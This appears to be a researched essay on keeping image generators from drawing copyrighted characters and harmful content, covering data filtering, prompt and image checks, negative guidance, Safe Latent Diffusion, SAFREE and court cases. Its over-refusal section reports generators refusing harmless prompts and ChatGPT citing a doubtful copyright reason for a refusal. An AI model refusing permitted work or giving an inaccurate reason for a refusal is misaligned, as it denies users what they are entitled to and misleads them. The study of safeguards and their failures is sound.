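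The researchers then adapted the art-free model to each of 17 artists by training a small set of additional weights on 9 to 50 of the artist's works, 22 on average. In a study with 42 participants, 76% of the choices favoured the adapted model over Stable Diffusion 1.4 prompted with the artist's name. The adapted model won only 31.5% of comparisons against Stable Diffusion with StyleAligned, a method that copies the style of a reference picture without any training. StyleAligned worked poorly on the art-free model, so earlier exposure to art still helps. The painter Alan Kenny, who let the team use 11 of his works, called the experience "terrifying and a bit exciting at the same time". He found the results weak in composition but said that people who knew his paintings would recognise them as his.

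I would not read this as showing that filtering is useless.

With the filter, a user who wants a style has to collect about 20 pictures and train the model on them instead of just typing a name. Users of a hosted service usually can't train the model, so the filter can be effective there, but anyone who has downloaded the weights can. When users complained about version 2.0, Emad Mostaque, then head of Stability AI, said they were free to fine-tune the model on the material it lacked.

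### Building a missing category from parts

A model can also produce some missing content without any new examples, because it learns shapes, materials, colours and the words that go with them, and a prompt can combine these in ways that no training image did. If a developer deletes every picture of Mario, the data will still contain moustaches, red caps and blue overalls. A model trained on what remains wouldn't associate his name with his appearance, but it could still produce someone who looks a lot like him from a description.

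Ren and colleagues found signs of this in their own model. They used an approximate method to estimate which training images had most influenced a given picture. For a picture in the style of Picasso, the top five were all paintings from the small added set. For pictures in the styles of Matisse and Lichtenstein, the top five were ordinary photographs, which suggests that much of what the model needed was already in the training data before the small set was added.

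To stop a model from combining two concepts, a developer has to remove at least one of them from the training data, and that one may be harmless by itself. *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026), by Black Forest Labs, argues for filtering out nudity in general as well as known illegal images, partly because users could otherwise combine lawful features into an unlawful picture. Mostaque defended the filter in Stable Diffusion 2.0 on similar grounds, saying that no critic could explain why a model should include both sexual content and images of children. In *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (2025), Creţu, Kireev and colleagues studied removing images of children instead. They found that current filters gave limited protection to closed models and none to open-weight ones. The filters also made it harder to generate harmless pictures of children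 or changed how they looked.

### Models trained on licensed pictures

Some developers select images by licence instead of by content. CommonCanvas, a family of open models described in *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024), was trained only on images under Creative Commons licences, which let anyone reuse a work on certain conditions. Most of these images had no usable captions, so an existing model, BLIP-2, generated them. CommonCanvas performed about as well as Stable Diffusion 2 with less than 3% as much data. In one comparison, Stable Diffusion 2 produced a recognisable Elsa from Disney's *Frozen*, but a small CommonCanvas model did not.

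A larger CommonCanvas model was less successful at avoiding other characters. *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (2026) shows recognisable pictures of Spider-Man, Mickey Mouse, Darth Vader and Iron Man generated by this model, which was trained on Creative Commons data. These are selected examples, so they show that the model can draw the characters but not how often it does.

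The paper describes the training data as free of copyrighted images of such characters, yet it prints examples of Spider-Man, Mickey Mouse and Darth Vader from the dataset next to the generated pictures. The most likely explanation is that a licence covers the photograph but not everything in it. Someone who photographs a fan in a Spider-Man costume can let anyone use the photograph, but has no rights to Spider-Man.

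Removing duplicates doesn't solve this either. OpenAI found that predecessors of DALL·E 2 reproduced training images almost exactly for a few hundred of 50,000 test prompts. After it removed near-duplicates, which made up almost a quarter of the data, it found no such cases. Deduplication stops a model from memorising one picture of Spider-Man, but the model can still learn what he looks like from a thousand different pictures of him.

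Adobe says it trains its Firefly models only on licensed content, such as its own stock-photo library, and on works whose copyright has expired. But the library also contained AI-generated images. Tom's Guide's *Adobe Firefly used thousands of Midjourney images in training* reported that such images made up about 5% of Firefly's training data, and that some came from Midjourney, a competitor trained on web images. Firefly could have learned from those images to draw anything Midjourney could. When GZERO Media asked Firefly's video model for Mickey Mouse on a bicycle, the resulting video did not show him. A single request is weak evidence, and the training data may not be the reason, because Adobe also checks prompts.

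### What developers filter now

Developers of current models say much less about their filters than OpenAI did about DALL·E 2. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, from September 2026, mentions safety classifiers that "help prevent or reduce" harmful or sensitive training content, and gives sexual content involving minors as the example. It doesn't give the classifiers' threshold, the share of images discarded, or figures on who appears less often as a result.

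Black Forest Labs works with the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, to remove known abuse images from its training data. The company reported that later fine-tuning reduced violations in its FLUX.2 models by 77% to 98% compared with earlier checkpoints, in tests with nearly 4,000 prompts. Those checkpoints had already been trained on filtered data, so filtering alone had not prevented all violations. The company reported no comparison with a version of the same model trained on unfiltered data, so it is unknown how many violations filtering prevented. The tests also did not measure how well the safeguards survive further training by users.

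European law required Black Forest Labs to publish a summary of the training data for FLUX 3. *Template for the Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) reports more than a billion images, including licensed images and some generated by the company's earlier models. The company uses a US government list of notorious piracy markets to help decide which websites to exclude. It describes how it removes illegal content in one sentence about preprocessing, deduplication and filtering, and links to its policy.

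None of these three documents lists characters, logos or weapon designs among the content that the companies filter out of training data. This may be partly because such a filter is hard to extend once a model is trained. If a court decided that a character the developer had left in was protected after all, the developer would have to train a new model without it or try to erase it from the old one. Adding a character is easier, since a developer that had left out Mickey Mouse could use a little fine-tuning each January to add the versions of him that had just entered the public domain.

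## Screening prompts and finished images

If a developer leaves characters and logos in the training data, a hosted service can still block them by checking or rewording the prompt before the model generates an image, or by checking the image before the user sees it.

These safeguards are separate from the image model, so a company can change them without retraining the model and keep them when it replaces the model. OpenAI kept its safeguards when it moved from DALL·E to a new generator in March 2025. DALL·E removed noise step by step, while the new model is autoregressive, meaning that it builds a picture piece by piece, much as a language model builds a sentence. Despite this difference, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes the new model as relying on the existing safety infrastructure.

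### The path of a request

Suppose that someone asks for "Mario riding a bicycle" on a service that uses all the common safeguards. The request goes through six steps:

1. Software compares the prompt with a list of blocked names. "Mario" is on the list, but it is also an ordinary first name, so a careful service would only flag the request at this point.
2. A language model reads the whole prompt against a written policy. It can use context that a list ignores, such as the words "my uncle Mario". If the request clearly breaks the policy, the service refuses it here, before spending any computation on a picture.
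3. If a milder version would be acceptable, a language model rewrites the prompt. "Mario" might become "a cheerful plumber".
4. The image model draws the rewritten prompt, perhaps with a negative prompt (text that generation is steered away from).
5. A classifier or a vision-language model checks the picture. No other step can notice a Mario whom nobody asked for.
6. The service shows the picture or a refusal message.

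In ChatGPT Images 2.5, which OpenAI released in September 2026, a language model first decides whether the request breaks a policy. A separate "safety reasoning model", which handles both text and images, then checks everything that goes into the generator and the picture that comes out. When a user uploads a picture to edit, the service analyses it together with the instruction, because "take off his jacket" may be fine for one photograph and not for another. OpenAI does not mention a list of names in its description, though it may use one. Its *Deployment safety* page lists a newer version, 2.6.

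### How much each check catches

The best public figures on how these checks work together are in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (April 2026). OpenAI wrote prompts meant to produce forbidden images, such as violent or sexual ones, and had the model generate them. An automated grader judged each image ten times, and OpenAI counted it as a violation if the judgements agreed. OpenAI then worked out which violations each check would have caught. It tested the model in its ordinary "instant" mode and in "thinking" mode, in which the system reasons about the request and can search the web before generating an image.

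| | Instant mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Violations | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Violations caught by the prompt check | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Violations caught by the image check | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Violations caught by at least one | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Violations missed by both | 27 images | 58 images |

The image check caught more violations than the prompt check in both modes, which makes sense because it examines what the model actually drew. But the prompt check caught 60 violations in instant mode that the image check missed, so dropping it would let more violations through. If the two checks made their mistakes independently, they would both have missed about 20 images in instant mode and 56 in thinking mode. They actually both missed 27 and 58, so using them together seems to work nearly as well as using two independent checks.

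OpenAI reports that 99.1% of outputs were safe in instant mode and 99.2% in thinking mode. But the filters missed a much larger share of violations in thinking mode, 1 in 8 compared with 1 in 25 in instant mode. OpenAI trained the thinking model to turn a bad request into a safe one, so the filters had far fewer violations to catch. I suspect those violations were also harder to catch, since the model had already made the obvious cases safe.

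For Images 2.5, OpenAI broke the results down by policy. Across all test prompts, the service showed an unsafe image for 1.09% with the main model, compared with 1.64% for version 2.0, but this difference was not statistically significant. Of the prompts about sexual content, the service blocked 89.1% and showed an unsafe image for 0.52%. Of those about violent and nonviolent wrongdoing, it blocked only 10.2% and showed an unsafe image for 2.86%. The service therefore blocked 99% of the sexual content prompts that did not produce a safe image, compared with 78% for wrongdoing. A viewer can usually recognise a nude from the picture alone, but often can't tell whether a picture helps someone commit a crime.

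These tests include no harmless prompts, so they do not measure how often the service refuses requests it should allow. Both cards are about harm to people and report no results for copyright or trademarks, such as how often ChatGPT draws Mario.

Images that give dangerous instructions are closer to the "weapon designs" category than pictures of guns are. OpenAI tested Images 2.0 by asking it for images, such as infographics, that could help a novice make biotoxins and similar substances. A bioweapons expert judged a few of them accurate enough to possibly help. OpenAI then wrote a biological-risk policy for images, applied it to all inputs and outputs, and tested the monitor on 772 images of this kind. It reported that the monitor's recall (the share of forbidden images it catches) and precision (the share of its alarms that are correct) were comparable to those of its text filters, but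 gave no numbers. OpenAI also reviews conversations after the fact and suspends some accounts that show a pattern of biological misuse. These reviews can catch someone who spreads a harmful project over many innocent-looking pictures, which a check on a single picture cannot.

### Rewriting the request

The fullest public experiment on copyrighted characters dates from 2024. He and colleagues tested whether rewriting prompts and adding negative prompts could stop Playground v2.5 from drawing 50 popular characters. They also measured consistency, the probability that a vision model answers "yes" when asked whether the picture shows the character's general type. They ran each combination three times. These are some of the averages:

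| Prompt | Negative prompt | Characters detected (of 50) | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character's name | None | 30.3 | 0.75 |
| Character's name | "Copyrighted character" | 30.3 | 0.74 |
| Character's name | Name and ten keywords | 20.7 | 0.72 |
| Rewritten | None | 14.3 | 0.80 |
| Rewritten | "Copyrighted character" | 17.3 | 0.80 |
| Rewritten | Name | 7.7 | 0.81 |
| Rewritten | Name and ten keywords | 4.3 | 0.81 |

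Prompt rewriting alone cut the number of detected characters by about half. He and colleagues found that the rewritten prompts that still produced the character contained an average of 0.67 words that often appear beside the character's name in web captions, compared with 0.39 in those that did not. A rewriter that stays close to the user's request will naturally include such words.

For anyone who wants to block a whole category, I think the most useful result in the table is that "copyrighted character" failed as a negative prompt. It made no difference to named prompts, and the rise from 14.3 to 17.3 for rewritten ones is within the noise. People rarely caption a picture of Pikachu "copyrighted character", so the model learns what Pikachu looks like but has hardly any way to learn what the broader category looks like. A negative prompt therefore has to name the specific member of the category,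 and a person or program first has to work out which one the user's prompt will produce.

He et al. assumed that this problem was solved and gave the system the correct character name each time. They sketched two ways to find the name automatically, and Chiba-Okabe and Su note that a language model can guess it from the prompt with high accuracy. That is believable for the 50 characters in the test, who are all famous, but much less so for the hero of a small webcomic, or when a prompt doesn't resemble any character but the model draws one anyway.

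Consistency rises from 0.75 to 0.81 mostly because rewriting makes short prompts more detailed. The measure also doesn't require the image to show the requested character, so a picture of an unfamiliar plumber counts as satisfying a request for Mario.

The count of four characters is uncertain because the detector was 82.5% accurate. If it had erred equally often on pictures with and without characters, it would have reported about nine characters in 50 pictures that contained none. It reported only four in the best condition, so false alarms there must have been rarer than that, and more of its errors may have been missed characters. The true number could therefore be somewhat higher than four, but detector errors seem unlikely to explain the fall from 30 to 4.

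The combination also worked on three other image models. On Stable Diffusion XL, the count fell from 33 to fewer than two. It worked less well on the video model VideoFusion, where the count fell from 28 to 11. All these models are now old, and the method needs access to the generation process. DALL·E users, for example, could not set a negative prompt, and a model without the usual guidance calculation has no obvious place for one.

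### Picking the most ordinary picture

Chiba-Okabe and Su's PREGen method adds a step that uses their measure of originality to choose which image the user sees. The service rewrites the prompt in 20 slightly different ways, generates an image from each with a negative prompt, and shows the user only the image with the lowest average distance to the other 19.

For example, suppose the prompt is "a man with a moustache" and the model draws four pictures. Three show unremarkable men and are a distance of 0.2 from each other. The fourth looks like Mario and is 0.6 from each of them. Each of the first three pictures scores (0.2 + 0.2 + 0.6) / 3 = 0.33 and the fourth scores 0.6, so the service discards the fourth. If most of the pictures showed Mario, the method would choose a picture of him. Using many different rewrites makes this less likely, because a phrase closely tied to a character will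 probably not appear in all of them.

In the test with characters' names, PREGen roughly halved what was left after rewriting and negative prompts, or did better:

| Model | No safeguard | Rewriting and negative prompt | PREGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playground v2.5 | 39.3 | 6.7 | 3.3 |
| PixArt-α | 28.0 | 2.7 | 1.0 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 41.3 | 1.3 | 0.3 |

The numbers are again characters detected out of 50, averaged over three runs. When the prompt described a character in about 50 words instead of naming it, PREGen left no detected characters on two models and one on the third. The rewriting method had reduced these counts to about one, so there was little room for improvement.

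These figures are not directly comparable with those of He and colleagues. Without any safeguard, Playground v2.5 produced 39 characters in one study and 30 in the other, although both used the same list of 50. That difference of nine is larger than most improvements either study reports for its finer adjustments, so comparisons within one study are safer.

PREGen uses a lot of computation because the service throws away 19 of every 20 pictures it generates, though ten pictures were enough to match or beat the simpler method. Its pictures also tended to follow the details of the user's prompt less closely, even when they showed the right general kind of character. A method that always picks the most typical picture can also exaggerate whatever the model already draws too often. If a model draws most doctors as men, PREGen will probably show a man nearly every time. Chiba-Okabe and Su mention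 this risk but don't measure it.

### Telling the model to be original

Could a service simply tell the model not to copy? Sarna, Li and von Gablenz (2025), in *Copyright Infringement Risk Reduction via Chain-of-Thought and Task Instruction Prompting*, tried this in December 2025. They work for the reinsurer Munich Re, which has an obvious interest in how large the risk is. They used the same 50 characters, but human judges decided whether each picture infringed. One of their additions asked for an entirely original creation, with inventive shapes, different colours and fantastical clothing. These are the shares of characters that the judges counted as infringing:

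| Safeguard | Stable Diffusion 2 | Stable Diffusion 3 | PixArt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (prompt gives the name) | 68% | 78% | 66% |
| Name, with the instruction | 6% | 72% | 60% |
| Name, with the name also as negative prompt | 12% | 16% | 44% |
| Rewritten, with negative prompt | 4% | 10% | 10% |
| Rewritten, with negative prompt and instruction | 0% | 4% | 4% |

The instruction worked very well on the oldest model and hardly at all on the other two. Sarna and colleagues suggest that larger models may have memorised the characters more firmly, but three models are too few to tell whether this is right, and they differ in much more than size.

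The study also tested a "chain-of-thought" version, which asked the model to follow steps and then consider whether its picture was legally distinct. A diffusion model cannot do that because nothing in its process checks the picture. The instruction that asked for different colours and clothing often did better, probably because a model can draw those. For the best combinations, the two versions differ by one character out of 50, which is too small a difference to favour either.

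Sarna and colleagues used human judges, which makes their study a helpful check on He and colleagues, whose detector was a language model. Both studies find that rewriting and negative prompts work much better together than either does alone. Sarna and colleagues also found that using the character's name as a negative prompt made images about 15% less relevant on Stable Diffusion 2 and sometimes left a background with no character on Stable Diffusion 3. No one would call such a background an infringement, but it would not give a user the snowman they asked for.

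Systems like OpenAI's thinking mode may do better here, because a language model that can reason rewrites the prompt before the image model starts. In OpenAI's test of its own policies, thinking mode produced violations about a third as often as instant mode. It is unknown whether it does as well with characters.

### Harmless requests that get blocked

Because forbidden images are rare in ordinary use, most of the images blocked by even an accurate filter can be harmless. Suppose 1 image in 1,000 shows a forbidden character, and the filter blocks 95% of those images and 2% of the others. Out of a million images, it blocks 950 that show a forbidden character and 19,980 harmless ones.

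The same filter would look excellent in a test like OpenAI's. If 22% of the images are violations, as in instant mode, 93% of the images it blocks are violations. With ordinary traffic, the figure is under 5% because violations are much rarer. A developer who tests only with prompts designed to cause trouble therefore learns very little about over-refusal, a filter's rejection of requests or images that its own policy allows.

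Even a small error rate matters at the scale of current services. ChatGPT users make more than 3 billion images a week, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5*. A false-alarm rate of 2% would block about 60 million harmless images a week. OpenAI has not published its actual rate for these models, which may be far lower.

How a service combines its checks matters a great deal. Take two checks that each catch 95% of blocked characters and wrongly flag 2% of the rest, and suppose that they make their mistakes independently:

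| Rule | Characters blocked (of 1,000) | Harmless images blocked (of 999,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Use one check | 950 | 19,980 |
| Block if either check objects | About 998 | About 39,560 |
| Block only if both object | About 900 | About 400 |

OpenAI blocks when either check flags a problem. This is reasonable for child abuse imagery, where a miss is much worse than a false alarm. For cartoon characters, a developer might well prefer to block only when both checks flag a picture, giving up 50 catches in 1,000 to spare nearly 20,000 harmless pictures. The gain would be smaller than in the table because real checks share some of their mistakes. The second check also takes time and computation, but it only has to run on the roughly 2% of pictures that the first check flagged.

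The research on over-refusal mostly concerns other kinds of content. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) built the *OVERT* benchmark from 4,600 prompts that look harmful but are not, and 1,785 that are harmful. They found that leading image generators often refused the harmless ones. They also tried rewriting the prompts to avoid needless refusals, but this often changed what the prompts meant. Rewriting a prompt, whether to get it past a filter or to keep a character out of the image, can therefore produce a picture the user did not quite ask for.

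The evidence on copyright filters is mainly complaints. In October 2025, soon after OpenAI tightened the rules for its video app Sora 2, users objected that it was rejecting their ideas with a notice about "similarity to third-party content". Some of those ideas surely did involve other people's characters, but nobody outside OpenAI could count how many did not. OpenAI closed the app in the first half of 2026, according to 王 (2026), *三条路线、一个赛点，谁能在AI视频的万亿牌局中笑到最后？*.

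*AI video supertest*, dantaylorwatt's comparison of video generators, contains a clearer case. In the prompt, an elderly woman with a teacup and an initialled ring sits in a room full of toy ducks and Christmas crackers, then performs an appendectomy. ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 refused. Its message suggested that the request might involve copyrighted characters, brands or real people, among other things, but the prompt names none of these. The toy ducks, the initials or the surgery may have set off the filter. Because the message lists so many possible reasons, the user can't tell what to change.

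A more specific refusal message is not necessarily more reliable. MediaPost asked ChatGPT for a violent picture of Snow White that would be unsuitable for young children. ChatGPT refused, on the grounds that she is a copyrighted Disney character and that showing her in a new context would be an unauthorised derivative work. The refusal may well have been right given the violence requested, but the explanation is doubtful, because Snow White was a fairy-tale heroine long before Disney filmed her and anyone may draw the fairy tale. A language model can produce a plausible legal reason without access to the rule that stopped the picture, so such messages are poor evidence of how a filter works.

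### A test of current services

The most recent comparison across companies comes from VN.ai, a startup that sells copyright testing of image generators and so benefits if the problem looks large. VN.ai tested 15 popular models for its first quarterly report, which the trade paper Deadline covered in October 2026. Midjourney v8.1 reproduced Hollywood studios' characters more often than any other model, according to Фильм Про's *Midjourney возглавила антирейтинг нейросетей по нарушению авторских прав голливудских студий*, a Russian summary of Deadline's coverage.

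All 15 models, including Google's Nano Banana, drew a protected character at least once when the prompt did not name one, so the problem that He and colleagues described in 2024 persists. But even a model that draws an unwanted character for only 1 prompt in 100 has a 99% chance of doing so at least once in 500 prompts. Comparing the models would require the rate for each and the number of prompts.

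VN.ai also measured what it calls brand safety, which concerns whether models put famous characters in scenes that could embarrass their owners, such as violence or drug use. Midjourney failed on 37% of text prompts. MiniMax H3, a Chinese video model, failed in 55% of cases when it started from an uploaded picture. An uploaded picture can supply the character without the prompt naming it, so a name list can't catch it and only the image check can. These percentages depend heavily on which prompts VN.ai chose and do not describe ordinary use.

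The report also offers some evidence that pressure from studios leads to better safeguards. In February 2026, Disney and Paramount Skydance sent legal letters to ByteDance after users filled social media with Seedance 2.0 videos of Spider-Man, Darth Vader and SpongeBob. ByteDance promised to add safeguards quickly, according to Ars Technica's *ByteDance backpedals after Seedance 2.0 turned Hollywood icons into AI “clip art”* (2026). It later reached a worldwide agreement with the Motion Picture Association, the studios' trade body, to strengthen intellectual property protection in its image and video models, according to Marketing-Interactive's *ByteDance strikes global deal with Hollywood to protect IP in generative AI*. VN.ai found that Seedance 2.5 did noticeably better after the studios' demands.

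As Фильм Про reports them, VN.ai's figures cover only what models wrongly draw, so it is unclear whether Seedance also began to refuse more harmless requests, such as the one with the toy ducks. The startup's founder, Nelson Chu, says the remaining failures persist because famous characters attract paying users. If he is right, some companies keep their filters weak on purpose, and better technology would make little difference.

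### What courts have asked for

Disney and Universal sued Midjourney in a federal court in California on 11 June 2025. According to *Lawsuit filed by Disney & Universal against Midjourney* (Radel-Cormann, 2025), it was the first case that major Hollywood studios had brought against a generative AI company. Warner Bros. sued Midjourney too in September, and the court has since combined the suits (Brooklyn Law School, *When AI Draws Batman*).

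Most earlier copyright suits against AI developers were about training. The studios object to training too, but Bloomberg Government's *Disney’s Output Focus Puts Fresh Spin on AI Copyright Litigation* points out that they put more weight on the images the models generate. This makes filters central to the dispute, because a company can't undo having trained on Darth Vader but can stop showing him to users. Midjourney replied that it cannot police everything its users do and relies on copyright owners to notify it. This argument has some merit when an image may be a lawful parody, but it is weaker when a prompt asks for a film still of a named character, which is the kind of example the studios gave.

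Midjourney also argues that training on copyrighted images is fair use. In July 2026 the company was seeking evidence of how the studios use AI themselves, Grant (2026) reported in *Midjourney strikes back*. A judge had limited this evidence to uses that produced images and videos for consumers. Midjourney asked the court to lift the limit because the studios' internal work might show that they also train models on unlicensed material, according to Сизов (2026), in *Midjourney*. The studios' lead lawyer, David Singer, called the request a fishing expedition and said the studios want only to stop Midjourney from copying their films and shows, not to shut it down. The case was still going on in October.

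In December 2025, Disney announced a $1 billion investment in OpenAI and a three-year licence for OpenAI to generate pictures of some Disney characters. A filter on one service may therefore have to block a character that another service is licensed to generate.

In February 2024, the Guangzhou Internet Court in China ordered a website to improve its keyword filter so that ordinary prompts about Ultraman, a Japanese television superhero, would no longer produce substantially similar pictures. The website let paying users generate pictures of Ultraman. The court found that these pictures infringed the rights of the company that held the licence for China, and awarded it 10,000 yuan, or about $1,400.

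The website had started to block the word "Ultraman" before the ruling, but there are many Ultramen, and the name of one of them, Tiga, still produced infringing pictures in a test during the case. The court sensibly required the website to prevent infringing pictures under normal use, without prescribing a list of words to block or requiring the filter to withstand every determined user.

The licence holder also asked the court to make the website delete Ultraman from the training data. The court refused because the website had not trained the model. The website got its pictures from another company's generator through a paid connection, and the filter was the only part of the system it controlled.

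## Steering generation away from a category without changing the model

A company that runs the image model itself, unlike the website in the Ultraman case, can intervene while a picture is forming. At each denoising step, its software can compute what the forbidden content would add to the picture and adjust the image in the opposite direction. This leaves the model's weights unchanged, so the company can vary the adjustment from one request to the next. For example, it could steer away from Tintin for users in the European Union but not for users in the United States.

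### Subtracting a second prompt

The basic technique is negative guidance. The developer writes a negative text n, such as "gun", and wants pictures that fit the user's prompt c but not n. *Compositional Visual Generation with Composable Diffusion Models* (2022) expressed this aim as a probability. With a weight α for the prompt and β for the negative text, it becomes

p(x | c, not n) ∝ p(x) · p(c | x)^α / p(n | x)^β

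A picture x scores well if it is plausible in itself, fits c and does not fit n. By Bayes' rule, p(c | x) is proportional to p(x | c) / p(x), and the same holds for n. Taking logarithms then gives, up to a constant,

log p(x) + α[log p(x | c) − log p(x)] − β[log p(x | n) − log p(x)]

The slope of each logarithm shows how to change the picture to make it more probable, and the model's noise prediction is proportional to that slope. Putting the noise predictions in place of the logarithms gives the working formula:

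ε_u + α(ε_c − ε_u) − β(ε_neg − ε_u)

The first two terms are ordinary classifier-free guidance. Suppose that at one point of the latent ε_u is 0.2, ε_c is 0.6 and ε_neg is 0.5, with α = 7.5 and β = 5. Ordinary guidance gives 0.2 + 7.5 × 0.4 = 3.2. The negative term subtracts 5 × 0.3 = 1.5, which lowers the prediction to 1.7.

Much software uses a shortcut that replaces ε_u with ε_neg in the ordinary guidance formula. With the same numbers, this gives 0.5 + 7.5 × (0.6 − 0.5) = 1.25. The network then makes two predictions per step instead of three, but the developer can no longer set the strength of the negative text separately. The shortcut also takes up the input where users would put their own negative prompts.

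### Why harmless pictures change too

The subtracted term depends on the negative text and the current latent, but not on the user's prompt. If someone asks for a cordless drill, the half-formed image contains a grip and a short barrel, and the prediction for "gun" is likely to be strong at those points. The formula then subtracts the same 1.5 as it would for a pistol.

Armandpour, Sadeghian and colleagues (2023), in *Re-imagine the Negative Prompt Algorithm*, traced this to the derivation's assumption that the prompt and the negative text are independent. When the two overlapped, their test pictures lost the armchair, crown or horse named in the prompt. Their method, Perp-Neg, subtracts only the part of the negative direction that is perpendicular to the prompt's direction. Suppose the prompt contributes (4, 0) and the negative text (3, 2), with both weights set to 1. Plain subtraction leaves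 (1, −2), which removes most of the prompt's contribution, while Perp-Neg subtracts only (0, 2) and leaves (4, −2). This suits an artist who wants to remove a detail, but it is a poor safeguard. If the prompt and the negative text are both "gun", the two directions coincide, so the perpendicular part is zero and Perp-Neg does not remove the gun.

Dividing by p(n | x) can change even a picture with nothing gun-like in it. If one picture has a 1% probability of showing a gun and another has 0.1%, neither is a problem, but with β = 1 the division favours the second tenfold. *Dynamic Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models* (Koulischer, Deleu and colleagues, 2024) instead multiplies by 1 − p(n | x), the probability that the picture shows no gun, which is 0.99 for the first picture and 0.999 for the second. In the guidance formula, this makes the strength of the push away from the unwanted content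 proportional to p / (1 − p), where p is the current estimate that the content is present. This factor is 9 at p = 0.9, 1 at p = 0.5 and about 0.01 at p = 0.01, so the push nearly vanishes when the content is absent.

The effect of a negative prompt also depends on when it is applied. Ban, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Negative Prompts*, tracked the attention maps of Stable Diffusion 2 over 30 denoising steps. When "glasses" was in the prompt for a picture of a woman, the word's attention settled on her head within four steps. When it was a negative prompt, this took until the eighth step, because the network had to draw a face before it could remove glasses from it. Applying the negative prompt only in the first three steps sometimes added glasses to a picture that would otherwise have had none. Ban and colleagues explain that subtracting an object's features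 from an empty background leaves a pattern in the shape of that object.

### Safe Latent Diffusion

Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Latent Diffusion*, made the subtraction conditional on what is happening at each point of the latent. The inputs are the user's prompt and a fixed text of 20 unwanted themes, among them "violence", "theft" and "weapons". At every step, the network makes three predictions: ε_u without text, ε_c for the prompt and ε_S for the unwanted themes. For each number in the latent, the software then does the following:

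1. It computes ε_c − ε_S. If the result is at or above a threshold λ, it leaves the number alone.
2. Otherwise it multiplies the size of the difference by a large scale and caps the result at 1. This is the weight μ.
3. It uses ε_u + α(ε_c − ε_u − μ(ε_S − ε_u)) as the prediction.

The result is an ordinary noise prediction, altered only in places. In the earlier example, ε_c − ε_S is 0.1. At the "medium" setting, λ is 0.01, so the prediction stays at 3.2. At the "max" setting, λ is 1, the weight reaches its cap, and the prediction falls to 0.2 + 7.5 × (0.4 − 0.3) = 0.95. At all settings except "max", the intervention starts only after 7 to 15 steps, so that the composition can form first. A momentum term strengthens the adjustment where its direction stays the same from step to step.

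To test the method, Schramowski and colleagues built I2P, a collection of 4,703 prompts that is now a standard test. They searched Lexica, a public gallery of Stable Diffusion images, for 26 keywords in seven categories, such as violence and illegal activity, and took the prompts behind up to 250 images for each keyword. Real users wrote these prompts, and few are openly offensive. An automatic scorer rated only 1.5% as toxic, so a list of forbidden words would miss most of them.

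The evaluation used ten generated images per prompt and counted an image as inappropriate if either of two classifiers flagged it. Q16 checks for many kinds of offensive or disturbing content, and NudeNet checks for exposed body parts.

| Safeguard on Stable Diffusion 1.4 | All I2P prompts | Violence prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 43% |
| Unwanted themes as a plain negative prompt | 18% | 24% |
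| Safe Latent Diffusion, weak | 29% | 36% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, medium | 19% | 23% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, strong | 13% | 17% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, max | 9% | 14% |

The plain negative prompt did about as well as the medium setting. Schramowski and colleagues estimate that the classifiers' false-alarm rate is roughly equal to the figures at "max", so most of the images still flagged there may be harmless.

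In a user study, about 63% of judgements rated the steered image as equal to or better than the original in quality. Schramowski and colleagues took this as a slight preference for steering, but the figure includes ties, so it does not establish a preference. The remaining judgements, over a third of the total, rated the steered image as worse.

### Measuring whether the target is there

Later work tried to base the strength of the push on better evidence. Choi, Oh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Concept Removal Guidance* that the factor p / (1 − p) becomes extremely sensitive near p = 1. It roughly doubles, from 49 to 99, between p = 0.98 and p = 0.99, so a small error in the estimate of p causes a large error in the picture.

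Their own method compares distances between predictions that the network has to make anyway. Leaving out scaling factors, the estimate at one step is

‖ε_c − ε_u‖² − ‖ε_c − ε_neg‖²

With the earlier numbers, this is 0.16 − 0.01 = 0.15, so the prompt is behaving much like the negative text. If a harmless prompt had ε_c = 0.1, the result would be 0.01 − 0.16 = −0.15. The software adds up these values over the whole latent and the steps so far. If the total exceeds a threshold, it applies a correction proportional to the excess.

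Choi and colleagues tested their steering method on prompts that search algorithms had built to make Stable Diffusion 1.4 produce violent images. On one set of prompts, the Q16 classifier flagged 99% of images without a safeguard, 76% with fixed negative guidance and 30% with their method. Their method also changed harmless images less, with an FID between steered and unsteered images of 38 on ordinary captions, compared with 51 for fixed guidance.

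Choi and colleagues' tests on nudity cast some doubt on the earlier ranking. On one set of adversarial prompts, Safe Latent Diffusion at its "max" setting left 79% of images unsafe, while plain negative prompting left 21%. The negative text may explain part of the difference, since Choi and colleagues used seven terms about nudity, while the standard text for Safe Latent Diffusion covers 20 themes.

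All these methods depend on guidance that uses several predictions, which many fast models no longer use. *Normalized Attention Guidance* (2025) reports that ordinary negative guidance fails completely in models that generate an image in a few steps. Its method moves the subtraction into the attention layers and limits the size of the resulting features. *VSF* (2025), also for few-step models, flips the sign of attention values that come from the negative prompt.

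### SAFREE: changing the prompt's embedding

Instead of correcting the noise prediction, a developer can correct the text vectors before they reach the network. Yoon, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *SAFREE*, start with the user's prompt and a list of phrases that describe the target. The vectors of these phrases, set side by side as the columns of a matrix C, span a target subspace. The part of any text vector p that lies in this subspace is P_C p, where

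P_C = C(CᵀC)⁻¹Cᵀ

The software first looks for the words that bring the prompt closer to the target subspace. It leaves out each word in turn, averages the vectors of the rest, and measures the distance from this average to the subspace. If leaving out "rifle" noticeably increases the distance, "rifle" brought the prompt closer to the target. The software marks a word when the distance without it is more than 1% above the mean of the distances measured when each of the other words is left out.

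It then replaces the vector of each marked word with

P_I (I − P_C) p

The factor I − P_C removes the part of a marked word's vector that lies in the target subspace. If the target were the first axis of a plane, the vector (3, 4) would become (0, 4). The factor P_I then projects the result back into the space spanned by the user's own prompt, so the network still receives something like a normal sentence. Unmarked words keep their vectors. The software uses the edited prompt embedding for a limited number of denoising steps. A last component weakens some of the coarse structure in the image features that the edited prompt would otherwise emphasise.

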